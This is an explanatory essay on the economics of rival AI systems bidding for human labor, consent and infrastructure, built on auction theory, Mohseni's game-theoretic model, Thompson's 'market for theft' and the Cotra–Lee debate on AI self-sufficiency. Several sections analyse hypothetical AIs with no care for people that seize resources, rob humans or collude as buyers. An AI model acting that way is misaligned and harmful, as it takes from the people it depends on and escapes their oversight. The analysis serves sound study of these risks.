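# Competition among AI systems and the price of human cooperation

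## How competing buyers set the price of something scarce

The economics of competition among AI systems for human cooperation concerns what AI systems would give people in return for things the systems cannot supply for themselves, and especially whether several rival systems would give more than one system on its own. Economists worked out in the nineteenth century how buyers who want the same scarce thing push up its price. The open question is whether the higher price would last, or whether people would receive it only until AI systems learned to manage without them.

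Suppose two AI systems, run by rival companies, each plan to open a data center in the same region and need power for it. The regional grid operator, which decides who may draw electricity from the lines, has room for only one more large customer this year. A single applicant would need to offer the operator little more than the cost and trouble of connecting it. With two applicants, either can beat a low offer by offering slightly more. How high do the offers go, and what happens to them once the systems can generate their own power cheaply?

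The price in such a deal can be money, a share of resources, a legal right, a promise of protection, or anything else the buyer gives in return. The arithmetic is the same whether the buyer is the AI system itself or the company that runs it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether people and AI will go on needing each other, treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. That definition is sufficient for the pricing argument.

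### What people can withhold

The grid operator controls all three inputs that humans can supply to an AI system or withhold from it: labor, consent and access to infrastructure. Engineers have to design, install and maintain the connection, and they can refuse the job, strike or quit. Consent includes the operator's signature, a planning board's vote and a landowner's permission to run a cable across a field. It takes almost no effort to give or withhold, but a refusal has force only as long as somebody enforces it. Infrastructure includes land, power and chips, and an owner can refuse to sell access or cut it off later.

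These inputs differ in what remains after a refusal, since a substation stays where it is but an engineer's labor leaves with the engineer. Mohseni advises people who want to keep some leverage to watch how much of what AI systems need, including labor, chips and power, still requires humans, as well as how capable the systems are.

### From undercutting to overbidding

The standard account of price rivalry began with sellers. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand reviewed Augustin Cournot's 1838 book, in which two men own springs of identical water. Bertrand objected that the two would never settle on a price. At any price they shared, either owner could cut his slightly, attract nearly all the customers and double his revenue, until the other did the same.

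Later economists turned this remark into a model, which they named Bertrand competition, by adding a production cost that sets a floor on the price. Each seller names a price and keeps improving the offer until no profitable improvement is left. Suppose each bottle costs 3 to fill. The owners undercut each other at any price above 3 but lose money on every sale below it, so both end up charging 3. Two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost. If one owner can fill a bottle for 3 and the other only for 5, the cheaper producer charges just under 5, which the rival can't match without losing money.

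When two buyers compete instead of two sellers, they improve their offers by raising them, and they keep raising them until one would rather lose than pay more.

In 1888 the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk worked through the case of competing buyers in *The Positive Theory of Capital*, starting from the rule that an exchange happens only if the buyer values the thing more highly than the seller does. In his example, a horse's owner values it at £10 and a peasant values it at £30. If the peasant is the only buyer, the price can land anywhere between those two figures, depending on who haggles better. If a second buyer values the horse at £20, the two bid against each other until the second buyer drops out at £20, and the peasant pays something between £20 and £30. Adding three more buyers with limits of £22, £25 and £28 narrows the range to between £28 and £30. Competition among the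 buyers has raised the bottom of the range from £10 to £28, although the horse is no better than it was.

The owner's £10 is what economists now call a reservation price, the least a seller will accept. The grid operator's reservation price would cover the cost of making the connection plus whatever the operator gives up by making it. If a nearby factory would pay 20 for the same connection, the operator has no reason to take 19 from an AI.

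If no buyer is willing to pay the reservation price, r, there is no deal. A single willing buyer pays r. When two or more buyers compete, the winner pays the larger of r and w₂, where w₂ is the most that the runner-up would pay. The competition premium is the extra that people get from having rival buyers, max(r, w₂) − r.

Both halves of the rule set the price at one end of Böhm-Bawerk's ranges. The runner-up's limit is the exact price in an ordinary rising auction with no minimum price, because bidding stops when the second-to-last bidder leaves. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed a rule that gives the same outcome with sealed bids, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A seller who knows that the winner is desperate might still hold out for more. Taking r as the single buyer's price assumes that the buyer has all the bargaining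 power. This is the textbook case of monopsony, a market with one buyer, who can name a low price and wait because the sellers have no one else to sell to.

*Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) found that another buyer is worth more to a seller than negotiating skill. In its simplest case, the seller would accept any price above zero, and a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. With one buyer, the seller does best by setting a take-it-or-leave-it price of 0.5, which the buyer accepts half the time, so the seller makes 0.25 on average. A seller with no negotiating skill who has two such buyers, and must accept the final bid in an auction, receives the lower of the two valuations, which averages a third. The result generalizes under fairly standard assumptions, so a plain auction with one extra bidder earns more on average than the best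 possible negotiation without that bidder.

An extra bidder helps the seller only if that bidder is serious, meaning they value the thing at least as much as the seller does. Bulow and Klemperer calculate that a second bidder with only a one-in-ten chance of being serious is worth a tenth as much to the seller as one who is certain to be. An AI system with cheap power of its own may still bid for power from the grid operator, but it will not raise the price.

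### The most a buyer will pay

The most an AI system will offer for an input depends partly on the input's marginal value, which is what one more unit adds to the system's results. In Böhm-Bawerk's example, a manufacturer who can sell the goods made from a hundredweight of iron for 20 shillings will pay up to 20 shillings for the iron.

When there are many units to sell, the price depends on the marginal use, which is the least valuable use that still gets supplied. If the mines hold enough iron to supply every manufacturer whose limit lies between 6 and 20 shillings, the price settles at about 6 for all of them, including those who would have paid 20. An AI system may value its first grid connection highly and its tenth very little, so its bid depends on what the next connection is worth to it. Scarcity matters too, because if the operator had room for both data centers, neither system would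 need to outbid the other.

The most the system will pay also depends on the substitute cost, which is what it would have to spend to get the same result without the human. Here that might be the cost of gas turbines and batteries on the data center's own land. Say the task is worth v to the system, the operator asks a price p, and the substitute costs c. Dealing with the operator leaves the system with v − p, using the substitute leaves it with v − c, and giving up on the task leaves it with nothing. Dealing with the operator is the best option only if p is no more than v and no more than c. The system's limit is therefore the smaller of v and c, and the substitute lowers that limit only if it costs less than the task is worth.

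For example, the connection might enable a task worth 100 to either of two identical systems, while the operator's reservation price is 20.

| Cost of the substitute | Most either system will pay | Price with one buyer | Price with two rivals | Competition premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute exists | 100 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | No deal | No deal | 0 |

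With no substitute, the rivals bid up to the full value of the task, and the operator collects 100 where a lone buyer would have paid 20. A third system with the same limit would not raise the price. If turbines are available at 80, neither system will bid more than 80. If turbines cost 25, the operator still makes a sale and earns slightly more with two buyers than with one. If they cost 5, nobody hires the human, because the operator won't accept less than 20 and neither system will offer more than 5.

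In the first three rows, the lone buyer's price stays the same and only the premium falls. The premium shrinks by exactly as much as the substitute gets cheaper, reaching zero when the substitute costs 20. People therefore lose the benefit of competition once the substitute is as cheap as they are, even if it isn't free.

The value of the task also stops affecting the price once a substitute costs less than the task is worth. If the task in the third row were worth 1,000 or a million, the operator would still get 25. AI systems may one day produce enormous wealth, but we can infer little from that alone about what they would bid for human help.

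Rivals are rarely identical, and the operator gains less from competition when they differ. Suppose one system has no substitute and would pay up to 100, while the other can make its own power for 30. The bidding stops at 30. The operator might bargain the needier system up from there, as Böhm-Bawerk allowed, but rivalry alone adds a premium of only 10. With two bidders, a breakthrough by either is enough to remove most of the premium, even though the other is still just as dependent. More bidders give the operator some protection, because the price then depends on the second-neediest of them.

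Mohseni gets the same result for the human population as a whole. In that model, people can work with only one of several AI systems, and the systems bid by offering a share of resources. An AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it can produce without human cooperation. A system that wins by offering a share x keeps 1 − x of its full output, while a losing system gets only θ. Each system raises its bid until it would do equally well by winning or losing, at x = 1 − θ. In the second row of the table, for example, a system that spends 80 to do a task worth 100 by itself is left with 20, so its independence is 0.2 and people receive the other 0.8 of the value. The result holds only if the winning share is large enough to sustain the human labor, institutions and infrastructure involved, a minimum much like the operator's 20.

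The table's single-buyer price of 20 depends heavily on the assumption about monopsony. If a lone buyer and the operator were equally good at haggling, Böhm-Bawerk would expect them to settle about halfway between their limits. The single-buyer prices in the first three rows would then be 60, 50 and 22.5, and the premiums would be 40, 30 and 2.5. People who bargain well have less to gain from a second buyer. The pattern is still the same, because a cheap substitute sharply lowers the price even for a skilled negotiator.

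### What the example takes for granted

The table holds only if the buyers pay for the connection rather than take it by force or threat. There must also be only one seller, with no second operator ready to do the same job for less.

The buyers also have to compete. They could agree to offer 21 and share the connection, or one could stay out this year if the other stays out next year. They might not need to communicate to do this. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of how AI agents may behave in markets, describes experiments in which independent pricing algorithms repeatedly played the same pricing game and learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Those algorithms set prices for sellers, and the table assumes that buyers do not similarly keep prices below that level. It also assumes that two systems are two separate bidders, but Mohseni points out that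 copies of one model, or several systems under one developer, may bargain as a single party.

The winning buyer then has to keep the deal. A grid connection lasts for decades, and an offer of 100 spread over twenty years is worth 100 today only if the operator can make the buyer keep paying. Hadfield and Koh write that voluntary trade presumes the basic structures of property, contract and agency law, which people built for people. When they wrote in 2025, AI agents had no system of legal identity and registration that would let one party take another to court.

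Finally, the example assumes that everyone seeks the largest gain they can get. Böhm-Bawerk knew this was a simplification. He thought humanity, custom and friendship often lead people to accept a smaller gain than they could have had, though almost never a loss. Mohseni's bidding result rests on the same simplification, since it sets the AI's concern for human welfare to zero. An AI with some concern for human welfare might pay the operator more than competition requires.

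### Where the views divide

People who accept this arithmetic still take four different positions on which row of the table describes the future. Mohseni argues that competition raises the price of human cooperation only while AI systems need humans, so the premium disappears as substitutes get cheap. A more hopeful position is that human work keeps a price even when AI can do all of it, because the computing power that would replace a person always has another valuable use. A third is that people will still be paid for things other than labor, namely what they own, what only they can agree to, and what AI systems need because they are rivals. The bleakest position rejects even the top row of the table and holds that competition fails to raise the price while AI systems still depend on humans, because human sellers undercut one another, the buyers act together, or the stronger side has no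 need to pay.

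## The view that competition helps humans only while AI systems need them

Mohseni's argument that the premium disappears as AI systems stop needing people relies on a model of humanity as a whole. Unlike the grid operator, who sold a single connection, people in the model sell everything they supply at once, so the price becomes a share of all resources.

### The most that one AI would give up

Suppose one AI and the whole human population divide one unit of resources (land, energy, materials). People get a share x and the AI keeps 1 − x. The AI turns its share into whatever it is trying to produce at a rate κ, its capability. An AI with κ = 10 produces ten times as much from the same resources as an AI with κ = 1.

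It reaches that rate only with human help, and people need a minimum share of resources, x̄, to sustain their labor, institutions and infrastructure. If they get at least x̄, the AI produces κ(1 − x). If they get less, they stop contributing, and the AI produces only κθ(1 − x), where θ is its independence. θ ranges from 0, where the AI produces nothing without people, to 1, where it produces just as much without them.

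Mohseni starts with an AI that has no concern for human welfare. If it ignores people and keeps all the resources, it produces κθ. If it gives them a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). Sharing is better only when 1 − x is larger than θ, so the AI will never give up more than 1 − θ. An AI that can do 40 percent of its work alone will give up at most 60 percent of the resources.

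Capability doesn't affect whether an AI pays for human help, because κ multiplies the payoff from both options. Suppose θ is 0.4 and people ask for 0.6. An AI with κ = 1 ends up with 0.4 whether it pays or not, and an AI with κ = 1,000 ends up with 400 either way. The more capable AI gains a thousand times as much from human help, but also a thousand times as much from going ahead without it.

The share that people receive for helping an AI depends on how much of the AI's work stops when they stop. A very productive AI may therefore pay its helpers poorly, as with the operator's connection, and an AI far superior to people may still pay them something. What a given share would buy in a richer world is a separate question.

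### What a single AI would pay

Mohseni judges whether a deal within that limit would be good for people by comparing it with the pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off people were when they had all the resources and no AI. In a negotiation, though, people are protected by their disagreement point, which is where they end up if they refuse the AI's offer today, and this can be much worse than the baseline. A town that turns down an AI's terms does not return to the world before AI. The AI may already have outbid the town for farmland and electricity, or may fight it for what is left.

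Mohseni models people's payoff as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with their share, but by less and less. Before AI, s is 1 and people hold everything, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. In the paper's main illustrations, AI has raised s to 3, so people need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

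A deal can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if 1 − θ is larger than both that third and x̄, which is Mohseni's exchange condition. With these numbers and a small x̄, the condition holds as long as the AI's independence is below two thirds.

People can also gain leverage by threatening damage. If the damage done when talks break down would equal a fraction γ of the AI's full output, the most the AI will give up rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. For the same sabotage or shutdown, γ is smaller when the AI is more capable. The results on competition do not account for such threats.

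When the exchange condition holds, a good deal exists, but a single AI with all the bargaining power would offer only the least that keeps people working. Mohseni illustrates this minimum share with x̄ = 0.05, which gives humans a payoff of 0.14, about a fifth of what they had before AI. In this example, people would accept that share if they would lose more than 78 percent of their pre-AI payoff in a breakdown. If they would lose only half, the AI would have to offer a share of about 0.13, which would become their reservation price.

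Even an AI that depends completely on people pays only 0.05 under these terms. It would give up almost anything to keep them, but it doesn't have to if they have nobody else to deal with and refusing would ruin them.

### How far rivals raise the share

Suppose two identical AIs want people as partners, but people can work with only one. If the winner offers x, it produces κ(1 − x), while the loser produces κθ. Bidding stops when these amounts are equal, at x = 1 − θ. If θ is 0.4, the offers rise from 0.05 to 0.60, where each AI produces 0.4κ.

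Labor economists use the same step in their models of wages. In *Labor market dynamics with sequential auctions*, an employer with no competitor offers unemployed workers the least they would accept. When other employers later try to hire those workers, Bertrand competition eventually gives them the whole gain from the job.

With x̄ at 0.05, and with people who would do worse than that without a deal, Mohseni's formulas give these shares:

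| Independence (θ) | Share from a single AI | Share from identical rivals | Competition premium | Human payoff with rivals, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 150% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 132% |
| 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 22% |

The premium is 1 − θ − x̄, so it shrinks by as much as independence (θ) grows. It reaches zero when independence is 0.95, at which point the AIs still need people for a twentieth of their work. Beyond that, neither a single AI nor a set of rivals would give people even the minimum, because supporting them would take more resources than the AIs would lose without their help. The exact cutoff depends on x̄, which nobody has measured. Mohseni tried values from 0.01 to 0.3 in a robustness check, and the premium would end at 0.99 with the lowest value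 and 0.70 with the highest.

Competition keeps people above their pre-AI baseline only until AI systems' independence reaches two thirds. Between two thirds and 0.95, competing AI systems still pay people more than a single AI would, but people are worse off than they were before AI.

Before that point the premium makes a large difference. Mohseni traces an illustrative path along which one AI becomes more capable, more independent and a stronger bargainer. People fall below their baseline 27 percent of the way along it, mostly because the AI bargains harder. Its independence doesn't pass two thirds until 63 percent of the way, so rivals bidding up to their limits would have kept people above the baseline between those two points.

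The robustness check points the same way. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, the exchange condition held in 62.3 percent, but people and a single AI reached a deal that satisfied it without any care on the AI's part in only 36.8 percent. Mohseni attributes the difference to the AI's bargaining power, and bargaining power is what an AI loses when it has a rival. (The percentages reflect the ranges of values in the check, so they are not probabilities.)

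### The reply to hopes for competition

Mohseni argues that competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share only to 1 − θ, which falls to zero as AIs stop depending on humans. Adding more AIs doesn't change this, since competition sets the price of human help but "does not create demand for what humans supply." This is a reply to the objection that people will always do well because AIs will always compete for them.

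The objection is harder to dismiss if rivalry can protect people without anyone paying them. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes AI systems so powerful that no government can punish them. Each dominates its own territory but can't take what its rivals hold, and each wants zinc that people produce. An AI that seizes all the zinc gets a large haul, S, but people then move part of their production to a rival's territory, and it gets only a small amount, s, in every later period. An AI that takes a tolerable amount gets T each time, which is less than S but more than s. Holding back is the better choice if

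patience × (S − s) ≥ S − T,

where patience is the value that the AI puts on the next period's output as a fraction of this period's. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI holds back if its patience is at least 0.5. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs attract people by robbing them less.

This still depends on human output being worth having. Thompson expects it to be, because an AI's computing power would have better uses than making zinc. Thompson doesn't work through the case where what people produce loses most of its value while the existing stock of zinc stays as tempting as before, but the inequality covers it. If S stays at 10 while T falls to 1 and s to 0.5, the AI will hold back only if it values the next period at least about 95 percent as much as this one. As T and s approach zero, the patience required approaches 1, which no AI in the model has. The threat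 to leave protects people only if their departure would make the AI worse off, so Thompson's argument has the same limit as an ordinary price.

### Rivals that need people to different degrees

Real AI systems would not all be equally independent. Mohseni's paper does not cover this case, but the reasoning carries over directly. Each AI compares winning with losing at its own level of independence, so it will bid up to 1 minus that level, whatever its capability. As in an ordinary auction, the bidding stops when the runner-up drops out.

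If three AIs bidding for human cooperation have independence of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95, their bidding limits are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.05. The most independent AI drops out at 0.05 and the middle one at 0.40. The neediest AI would have gone to 0.70, but it wins at about 0.40 because no rival is left to bid higher.

If the middle AI improves until its independence is 0.9, its limit drops to 0.10, and the price drops with it. The least independent AI hasn't changed and still can't do 70 percent of its work without people, yet people have lost three quarters of their share. The average independence across all AIs could therefore be a misleading guide to the price.

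The example gives each AI the same amount of resources. If the AIs have different amounts, people will compare how much each one offers rather than what share of its resources that is. An AI with independence of 0.9 and ten units of resources could offer up to one unit, which is more than an AI with a single unit can offer. Greater resources can therefore make up for a weak need for human help, although capability alone can't.

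The fall from 0.40 to 0.10 also depends on people being unable to haggle. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller who negotiates with two buyers, one of whom values the good at h and the other at a lower amount, l. The usual prediction for patient bargainers is that the seller gets h/2 or l, whichever is larger. If the two AIs' limits are 0.70 and 0.40, people get 0.40, as in the auction. If the lower limit falls to 0.10, they get 0.35 rather than 0.10, because the lower limit no longer affects the price and people split the gain evenly with the neediest AI.

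Abreu and Manea find that, without extra restrictions on how the parties behave, the seller could end up with anything from h/2 to h, sometimes after a costly delay. In the example, that means between 0.35 and 0.70, so even the worst outcome is far better than 0.10. For the seller to end up with 0.10, an AI must be able to dictate terms. Mohseni assumes that bargaining power grows with capability but does not derive it.

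People's share could be even higher than 0.35. That figure assumes the neediest AI is guaranteed the 0.3 it can produce alone and also gets half of the remaining 0.7. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, argued that an alternative affects a deal only if the bargainer would really take it, and their experiment supported that prediction. An even split of the whole unit would give the AI 0.5, which is more than it can make alone, so its threat to leave is not credible and people keep the other half. On this account, people who negotiate well lose nothing as an AI becomes more independent, until the amount it can produce alone (θ) passes 0.5. After that they get at most 1 − θ, as in Mohseni's model.

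### One seller, one partner and no care

The bidding result assumes that humanity acts as one seller, which it doesn't in practice. Mohseni finds that if an AI can get the same input from any of several groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. The shares in the table are what a united humanity could charge, or what a group could charge if it controlled something no one else can supply.

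The result also assumes that people work with only one AI, which forces the AIs to outbid each other. This assumption is realistic for an engineer's hour or a megawatt of power, but less so for a legal right or published knowledge, which people could grant to every AI at once. It is unclear how much a seller would lose by doing so.

Abreu and Manea (2024), in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, found that a seller who can serve every buyer may earn more by committing to turn some away. The best commitment of the kind they studied excludes one buyer but leaves open which one. For example, suppose three AIs each have one unit of resources and would give up at most 0.60 of it for human cooperation. If people serve all three, no AI fears being left out, and equally skilled bargainers settle at 0.30 each, for a total of 0.90. If people commit to serving only two, without fixing which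 two, Abreu and Manea's formula gives the full 0.60 from each AI served, or 1.20 in total. An exclusive deal with one AI brings in 0.60.

People who can coordinate could therefore earn more than they would by working with a single AI, and Mohseni's result may understate what they could collect. But if the AIs held all the bargaining power, each would pay only the minimum, and the result would overstate what people would get by serving all the AIs. No AI pays more than 1 − θ under any of these arrangements.

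An AI that cares about people might go above that limit, because it would benefit from their welfare as well as their work. Mohseni doubts that having several such AIs would help much. When one AI supports people, every AI that cares about them benefits, so each would rather let another provide the support. In the model, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The generous AIs also grow more slowly, because they keep less. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the level that matches the pre-AI baseline, or lower.

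Capability matters again once an AI cares about human welfare, because each unit of resources it leaves to people reduces its own output by κ. A more capable AI therefore has to care more before it will leave them the same amount. Under Mohseni's formula, a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power must put a weight of about 0.90 on human welfare when κ is 10, and about 0.999 when κ is 1,000. Those figures depend on how the two payoffs are measured, and on the assumption that the AI's demand for resources keeps growing with its capability. If its goals can be satisfied, much less care would be enough.

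### Whether independence follows capability

The analysis so far covers what happens to the price if AI systems become independent of people. Mohseni states plainly that the paper assumes they will become independent as they become more capable. On the illustrative path, capability rises from 1 to 1,000 while independence rises from 0.1 to 1, but only because Mohseni chose those numbers. Mohseni also allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI systems might always need people.

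In the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, suggested measuring machines' independence by how much an industry's output would fall if all its people were removed. If output would fall by 25 percent, the machines' independence is 0.75. Cotra writes that in every major sector, the fall would always have been 100 percent. Combine harvesters, for example, have multiplied what a farmer can do, but they would harvest nothing without farmers.

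Modern farming would lose well over 90 percent of its yield without machines and all of it without people. Machines can therefore become extremely valuable while their independence stays at zero. Cotra calls the point where machines can just barely keep an industry going by themselves "adequacy", and thought in 2026 that AI was very close to it in AI research. "Supremacy" is the point where removing people would increase output. Mohseni's scale stops at 1, so it can't represent cases where people reduce output.

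AI systems need more than AI research. In a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described what full independence would take. If everyone died, AI systems would have to maintain power plants and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centers. The robots for these jobs would already have to be in place, because an AI that could run a power grid still depends on people if they are the ones running it.

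Cotra thought such a self-sufficient AI population was more likely than not within ten years. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed in a joint interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), giving a median of 50 years and less than a 10 percent chance within 20. They disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee thinks that robots lack human hands' sense of touch, break down too often and cost too much to repair, and that much of what chip workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra thinks that robots' main weakness is their software, and that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on the tasks that are bottlenecks in chip production.

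The state of robotics gives Lee's view some support for now. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* attributes most demand for humanoid robots to research and marketing, since most of the robots can't do much useful work. But their production has grown faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, which Epoch AI considers some evidence that the growth could continue.

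Lee's forecast also suggests that the price might not decline as smoothly as the table implies. In the interview with Cotra, Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest, such as repairing a machine or unloading a self-driving truck. If AI systems can't run for long without that last 1 percent, their independence stays near zero even though they do nearly all the work. A united humanity could keep charging a high price until robots learned the remaining tasks, and the price could then lose most of its value within a few years.

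No one knows how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems, but Cotra guesses tens of millions. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain from mines to data centers, count the people it can't run without, and repeat the count as the number falls.

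## The view that human work keeps a price even when AI can do all of it

Several economists argue that people would still earn a wage even if Cotra's count fell to zero, meaning that AI systems could run the whole supply chain, from quartz mines to data centers, without human help. They reason that replacing a person takes computing power that could always do something else of value.

The opportunity cost of compute is the value of its best other use. This cost limits what a buyer will pay for human work, just as the price of gas turbines limited the bids for the grid connection. On this view, the limit never falls to zero, because compute always has another use.

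### A job the AI would do better

A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others by doing it, even if another party does the task better. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith gives the example of an AI that is a better doctor than any human. One gigaflop of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour with a patient. Smith says only that the doctor's time would be worth much less in any other work, so this example assumes $20 for an hour of engineering.

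| | Value as a doctor | Value as an engineer | Engineering given up per $1 of medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, one gigaflop | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2.00 |
| Human, one hour | $200 | $20 | $0.10 |

The AI and the human produce $1,020 if the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, but $2,200 if they swap. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in medicine, even though the AI is five times better at it.

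The doctor's hour is worth a fifth of what the gigaflop would produce treating the patient, so replacing it takes 0.2 gigaflops. That much computing power would otherwise produce $400 of engineering, so nobody would use it to replace work worth $200. The doctor can therefore charge up to $200.

Suppose computing power becomes so plentiful that the best remaining engineering projects are worth much less. Owners start using some of it for medicine, and extra appointments become less valuable too. If an extra gigaflop ends up being worth $600 in either job, the doctor's hour is worth a fifth of that, so the doctor is still paid $120 an hour for work that AI now does too.

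### A limit that applies only to machines

Smith's argument depends on AI facing a limit that people don't. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because the investor has only so many hours. AI likewise has only so much compute, which human brains and muscles don't use.

Technologists often reply that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do, and the opportunity cost of compute therefore rises without limit. That last step is too strong because it requires valuable uses to multiply faster than chips, and for decades they didn't. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, Trammell described Moore's law as the value of computation halving every 18 months.

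AI may have changed that. Patel said in the interview that an H100, an Nvidia chip that companies rent by the hour, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had since come out. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 percent. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a rate of $2.74 in actual deals and a median advertised rate of $3.53. By late November there was a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. These prices cover too short a period to show where the value of compute is heading.

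Wages and chip rents affect each other. If an H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour could do an hour of an engineer's work in that time, nobody would pay the engineer more than $2.74 for it. But at that rent, companies would want far more H100s than exist. Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, argues that the price of compute should then stay very high, because the work it does is so valuable. The rent would rise and the engineer's wage would fall until they met at a level that depends on how many chips there are.

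In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the blogger Steve Newman asked why the owners of AI wouldn't put every spare resource into chip factories. Smith mentioned Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, but agreed that the world could go on building older kinds. They concluded in their 2024 emails that the argument works if something limits how much AI can be built, whether a natural bottleneck or a cap on electricity for data centers. Newman doubted that a natural bottleneck would appear. In a later repost, Smith stressed that good jobs are possible rather than certain, and made an exception for energy, which people and data centers both need.

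### What a worker's hour is worth in compute

An economic model gives a more exact answer to Newman's question. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes an economy in which compute can do all useful work and its supply grows without end. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

human labor + compute ÷ α,

where α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labor. If α is 4, then 12 units of compute do as much as three people. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge that makes α finite for every task. AGI can therefore be able to do a job and still be too expensive to use for it.

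Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, because if the amount stayed fixed, the value of one more unit would rise without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

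In the model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy. Their number is fixed while the rest of the economy grows with compute, so one more unit of energy work becomes ever more valuable. AI needs a fixed amount of compute, α, to supply that unit. Sooner or later, moving that compute into energy adds more than it takes away from other uses. AI may never do some kinds of supplementary work, because one more unit may never become valuable enough to justify the compute.

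A small example economy illustrates the effect on wages. It has 100 people and two kinds of bottleneck work, and its output is the square root of the product of the two quantities of work. The wage is the output that one more worker would add.

| What AI can do | Units of compute | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Only the second task (α = 1) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
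| Both tasks (α = 1 for each) | 10,000 | 5,050 | 0.5 |
| Both tasks, but the first is harder (α = 4 and α = 1) | 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 |

People earn the most in the second row, where only they can do the first task. They lose this scarcity premium once AI learns that task. Restrepo finds that wages fall suddenly if AI's limited abilities had been holding automation back. If a shortage of compute had been holding it back, there is no sudden drop, because companies automate a group's last task only when compute has become cheap enough to match the group's wage.

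Restrepo rejects the idea that people and AI should each do only the task in which they have the comparative advantage, which is how many people understand David Ricardo's theory of trade. If people alone kept doing the first task, output in the third row would stay at 1,000 instead of reaching 5,050. Ricardo's own example, with two countries and two goods, requires only one of the countries to specialize. A country much larger than its partner makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. In Restrepo's economy, AI is the large country. People in the fourth row all do the first task, where each of them saves four units of compute, but AI does both tasks.

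Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the wage in such work is

wage = A × α,

where A is what one more unit of compute adds to output, and α belongs to the most compute-hungry task the worker can do. In the fourth row, A is 0.25 and α is 4, which gives a wage of 1. For the doctor, α is 0.2 gigaflops and A is $600 per gigaflop, so the wage is $120. If the doctor asked for $130, the employer would use compute instead.

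A × α is also the ceiling on wages for supplementary work that AI leaves to people. They earn less than that, because at a higher wage automating their work would be cheaper. This contradicts one of Smith's hopes, that people in a society made rich by AI will readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Patients might be willing to pay that much, but they won't have to unless replacing the doctor takes $2,000 worth of compute.

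Restrepo's model supports Smith's reply about cheap AI. If better algorithms cut α to a tenth of its value for every task, each unit of compute produces ten times as much, so A rises tenfold and the wage doesn't change. Workers lose out when algorithms improve most at the tasks where people save the most compute. For example, if α for the harder task in the fourth row fell from 4 to 1, the wage would drop from 1 to 0.5.

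Once AI does all the bottleneck work, more compute doesn't lower the wage either, because A settles above zero. Newman's limit on making more AI is therefore unnecessary in this model, and compute can grow forever as long as each new unit still adds something.

Mohseni's measure also applies to this economy. In the third row, AI could produce 5,000 of the 5,050 without people, so its independence is 0.99, and wages make up the remaining 1 percent of output. Mohseni and Restrepo agree that the human share of output shrinks toward zero as compute grows. But in Restrepo's model the wage does not fall, because total output grows as the human share shrinks.

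Restrepo goes further and finds that total wages never fall below their level before AI. The proof is a thought experiment in which a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces what it did before. If these workers were earning less than the value of that production in the wider economy, the move would increase total output. A competitive economy has already made every change that would increase output, so they can't be earning less.

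### Where the model could fail

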